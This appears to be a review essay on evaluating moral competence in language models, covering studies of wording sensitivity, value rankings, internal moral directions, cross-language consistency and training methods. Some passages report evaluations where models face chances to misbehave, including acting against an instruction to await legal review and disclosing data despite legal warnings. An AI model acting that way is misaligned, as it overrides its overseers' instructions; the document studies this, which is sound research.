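A model that always gives the expected verdict may still not be responding to what makes the act right or wrong. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

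They borrow the terms "competence" and "performance" from Chomsky, but their worry is almost the reverse of his. A speaker who stumbles over the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog knows more grammar than her reaction suggests, whereas a language model's answers may suggest more moral knowledge than it has. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that we often explain a person's good performance by the competence behind it, but can't safely do the same for a model.

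A model may reproduce patterns from its training text instead of working through the moral question, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Famous trolley cases are nearly useless for telling which it is doing, because the training text almost certainly contains them along with decades of philosophers' verdicts. Another difficulty is that a moral decision depends on many considerations at once, some of which aren't moral. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral outlooks, so one answer reveals little about whether it has any stable commitments.

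The distinction matters to a hospital that wants a model's help in allocating organs, because the hospital cannot test the model on every future patient's case. According to UAB, one co-author's university, Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

Existing tests often leave out evidence of how a model reaches its verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises most tests for using ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, and for seldom checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. A doctor deciding whether to tell a patient bad news has to notice for herself that the patient once asked not to know. A review by Snoswell and colleagues, cited in *Position* (2026), found that even when researchers score a model's reasons, they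 typically check for consistency or invented facts rather than whether the reasons support the verdict.

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' moral reasoning as well as their conclusions, and found that their scores on mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they did on this test.

### Changing what should not matter

Linguists use minimal pairs to find differences that matter. Researchers can also test for competence by changing a detail that should not matter and checking that the verdict stays the same.

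Shaw and colleagues did this with 60 "moral distractors", half short texts and half images. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They put a text before each MoralChoice scenario, joined by the word "Later", and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

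They tested the texts on GPT-4.1 and on three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the ambiguous scenarios, the texts shifted the probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In the clear scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 would choose the better action by almost 30 points.

Most of Llama's drop came from having any irrelevant text in front of the question. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any of the models. Tone mattered much more when Shaw and colleagues asked models to judge other people's conduct in 500 situations from the Norm Bank. With unpleasant texts, the probability that Gemma 3 would answer "wrong" was 48 points higher than with no text and 53 points higher than with neutral texts.

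Shaw and colleagues compare these results with experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics dispute such experiments. They also warn that their results may not hold for larger models. GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025, consistently showed smaller effects than the other models.

Larger models have a similar problem with wording. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to act at once. They wrote the story in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, and raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife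 reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

Morally irrelevant rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job. Yet the models also responded sensibly to the stakes, which are morally relevant. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, the rate of acting stayed roughly level as the stakes rose or moved fairly steadily in one direction.

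### Rankings that appear only on average

Someone who weighs moral considerations against each other should be able to rank wrongs, at least roughly. Her ranking should be transitive, meaning that if she thinks wounding a stranger is worse than betraying a friend, and betraying a friend is worse than insulting a judge, she also thinks wounding the stranger is worse than insulting the judge.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. The models read short descriptions of acts that violate seven values: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. These values come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral concerns fall into a few basic kinds. For each pair of acts, the models had to say which was worse. Seven acts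 make 21 pairs, and the researchers repeated them at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation. This gave 12 sets of answers for each model and 60 in all.

P(x,y) is the probability that a model calls x worse than y. The loosest test requires that if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least ½, then P(x,z) is at least ½. Only 36 of the 60 sets passed. A stricter test requires the model to agree with a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. Eight sets passed this test, six of them from GPT-5.2.

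A third test allows a model to switch between several orders, as a person might who cares more about loyalty on some days than on others. Within any one order, x cannot be worse than y, and y worse than z, without x being worse than z. For any mixture of orders it follows that

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Only 13 sets passed this third test, which for seven acts involves further conditions as well.

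But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. Averaging can create an order that was never there, as in this invented example with three acts.

| | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A than B, B than C, C than A |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | B than A, A than C, C than B |
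| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A than B, B than C, A than C |

The average of the two sets has an order, even though neither set has one. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

Averaging over the two orders of presentation may still be reasonable, since it corrects for any tendency to favour whichever act comes first. Averaging across levels of severity is harder to defend, because a mild betrayal may deserve a different rank from a serious one. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both at once, so their result doesn't show how much each contributed to the apparent ranking. They also note that the violations of physical care were more severe than those of loyalty at every level, which could explain why care came first.

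### When an inconsistency is only a slip

In the kidney experiments, people were inconsistent too, especially when the choice was close. We don't conclude from this that people lack moral competence, so it would be unfair to expect perfect consistency from a model.

Linguists can check a doubtful reaction to a sentence by letting the listener work through it on paper. Researchers can similarly let a model reason before it answers, or tell it what to ignore. Shaw and colleagues found that letting Qwen3, one of the small models, reason first did not help much in the clear scenarios. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help either, and it made two of them worse. Since the errors also occurred in clear cases, they count against the competence of these small models. Wasson and colleagues used a method that required an answer before any reasoning, so their results may underestimate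 what the same models can do when allowed to reason first.

The models' reasoning sometimes suggests another explanation. In one case, Qwen3 discussed how an earlier experience with a messy roommate might affect what the user would do. It was apparently predicting the user's behaviour instead of judging what they ought to do. This resembles Royzman's point about moral dumbfounding, that a participant who doubts the story is answering a different question from the one the researcher asked.

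Inconsistent answers are more excusable when a dilemma is a close call, but only up to a point. All three jobs that Libert and colleagues invented were dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. An undecided person would waver under any wording of the story. A model that nearly always acts under one wording and nearly never under another is responding to the wording, not wavering. The study had no human participants, though, so it doesn't show whether people would also react to the differences between the five versions.

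Consistency is not enough for competence either. In another of the jobs, a customer of a financial service asked how the company used personal data, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details almost every time. It kept giving them even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online, when a competent judge would have changed her mind.

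Libert and colleagues see two possible explanations for the instability they found. The models may have a settled way of deciding, which the wording distorts much as fatigue distorts a person's judgement. Or they may have no settled way of deciding, and their verdicts may depend partly on the wording itself. The researchers say their data fit both. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty in inferring people's values from their choices. With a model, however, researchers can also examine its internal workings.

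### Moral concepts inside the models

A language model turns the text it processes into lists of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and test whether, for example, sentences about cruelty lie in a different direction from sentences about disloyalty.

Yu, Yi and colleagues did this for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). To find a direction for care, they averaged the points for short stories about violations of care and subtracted the average for other stories. They repeated this for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models trained only to predict text, posts about a value scored higher on its direction than ordinary posts. The average gap was between 0.16 and 0.71 standard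 deviations, so the two groups overlapped a good deal. The further training that turns such a model into an assistant strengthened some of these directions and weakened others.

They also pushed the models along each direction while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and value, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the push. This partly answers Quine's objection, because it shows that the directions help produce the answers rather than merely fitting them.

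Finding a direction for a concept is easy, however. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple detectors for six moral values in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, detectors for tense, topic and other non-moral features worked just as well. But the moral directions were more similar to one another than the non-moral ones were. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral directions. The moral values therefore had something in common while remaining distinct. The shared element might be emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test for that.

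Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping, but the test had only six values and was too weak to rule it out.

These experiments found something more like parts of speech than a grammar, because a model can separate care from loyalty without having a principle for deciding between them. Reblitz-Richardson's results for dilemmas fit this, since the directions for two conflicting values accounted for only about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma. To show that a model uses a principle like double effect, researchers would have to find where it represents a harm as a means or as a side effect, then change that representation and see whether the verdict changes too.

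### The same case in another language

If a model had learned one moral system, it should give the same answer when a question is translated. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, speakers of each language had given their verdicts separately, so translation could not explain the differences. Models matched the local verdicts best in English, with an accuracy score of 0.75 out of 1. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

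The low scores may have as much to do with the models' Hindi and Arabic as with their morals, since even a competent judge will judge a story badly after only half understanding it. Farid and colleagues examined the explanations given by one of the better models and found that it reasoned similarly in most languages, appealing mainly to consequences in all of them except Hindi, where it appealed more to duties. Language affects people's moral judgements too. Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the story in a foreign language.

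Farid and colleagues also searched the training text of another model, OLMo 2, for passages that matched its answers. Only about 3 per cent of the words in its English answers came from such passages, so the model was not copying old verdicts, though it could still be imitating the way people argue.

Stronger models' moral judgements appear to differ less between languages. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six leading models, in nine languages, to rate the acceptability of acts such as bribing an official or evading tax in a set of stories, using a five-point scale. Average ratings for the ambiguous stories typically differed between languages by 0.04 to 0.34 points. Powdthavee suspected that the differences reflected how well institutions work where each language is spoken, since paying a bribe may seem more excusable where officials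 do nothing without one.

The evidence for this is weak. Answers differed more between languages on stories that left the state of the institutions unclear than on stories that did not involve institutions. But the main planned comparison, between unclear and explicit stories, was not statistically significant, and neither was the link between moral differences and the quality of institutions across all nine languages. If Powdthavee is right, the finding would fit Gert's view that most moral disagreements are about facts. A model's answers in Bengali might rest on different factual assumptions from its answers in Danish, and the answers would differ less once someone stated the facts.

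### Training on cases and training on reasons

Different moral rules can lead to the same verdict. "It's wrong to kill a bear to please your child" fits a rule against killing for trivial reasons, but it also fits a rule about bears. Delphi's builders needed a great many cases to exclude unwanted rules like the one about bears, and could never be sure they had excluded them all.

Stated principles have the opposite weakness. "Respect people's decisions" covers every case but does not settle what to do about the man with the bleeding ulcer. A model might also state a principle that has no influence on what it does. Shaw and colleagues cite several studies that found a gap between the values models state and those their actions reflect, or, in Mikhail's terms, between their express and operative principles.

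In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues compare several ways of training older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas that gave them a chance to misbehave. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test almost to zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

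The size principle is one possible explanation for the poor result with similar cases. A learner that sees only one kind of example has reason to infer a rule that covers only that kind. Advice to people covers a wider range of cases and usually includes reasons that apply beyond the case at hand. A child who hears "don't read your sister's diary, because she'd want to be asked" can work out that she should also ask before looking through her brother's phone.

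The experiments suggest that models learn more from cases when the cases are varied and come with reasons. They do not show that principles are better than cases, since advice and stories are full of cases. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported promising results from a hybrid of Delphi's learned judgements and explicit rules. They traced the idea to Rawls, who wanted people to use principles and judgements to correct each other.

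Reasons do not solve the problem either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, that alignment training, meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". The team found that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A person can likewise learn to be honest at work and still lie to his wife, but we would usually say he knows he shouldn't. If a model behaves well only in contexts like those it was trained on, it is harder to say what it has learned.

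### What models suggest about people

Dwyer and Mikhail argued that children's experience is too limited to explain the moral judgements they come to make. Language models have no inborn moral faculty, yet many give ordinary verdicts in clear cases. Yu and colleagues found distinct moral concepts in models trained only on text. This makes it more plausible that a general-purpose learner could acquire moral concepts from experience.

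It doesn't show that children learn this way. A large model's training text is far longer than what a child hears, and includes law reports, advice columns and philosophy. Millière argues that models can help settle such questions about grammar if researchers carefully control what the models learn from. A similar experiment on morals would train a model on the kind of talk that small children hear, then test it on new stories built like the loop and weight cases. If the model distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect, children would not need an innate principle to do so. Failure would not show that children do need one, because the model might lack something more general, such as an understanding of what people intend.

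Yu and colleagues also take their results to support the view that human morality has several distinct foundations and does not reduce to a concern about harm. But they chose the foundations beforehand and used labelled examples of each to find the directions. Their results are stronger evidence of differences in how people write about cruelty and disloyalty than of differences in the mental processes people use to judge them.

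The warning about averages also applies to people, and Wasson and colleagues mention that a similar artefact has appeared in research on human participants. To find out how many individuals share the ranking of trolley cases found in the averages of 42 countries, researchers would have to ask each person about all three cases, preferably more than once and in different orders.
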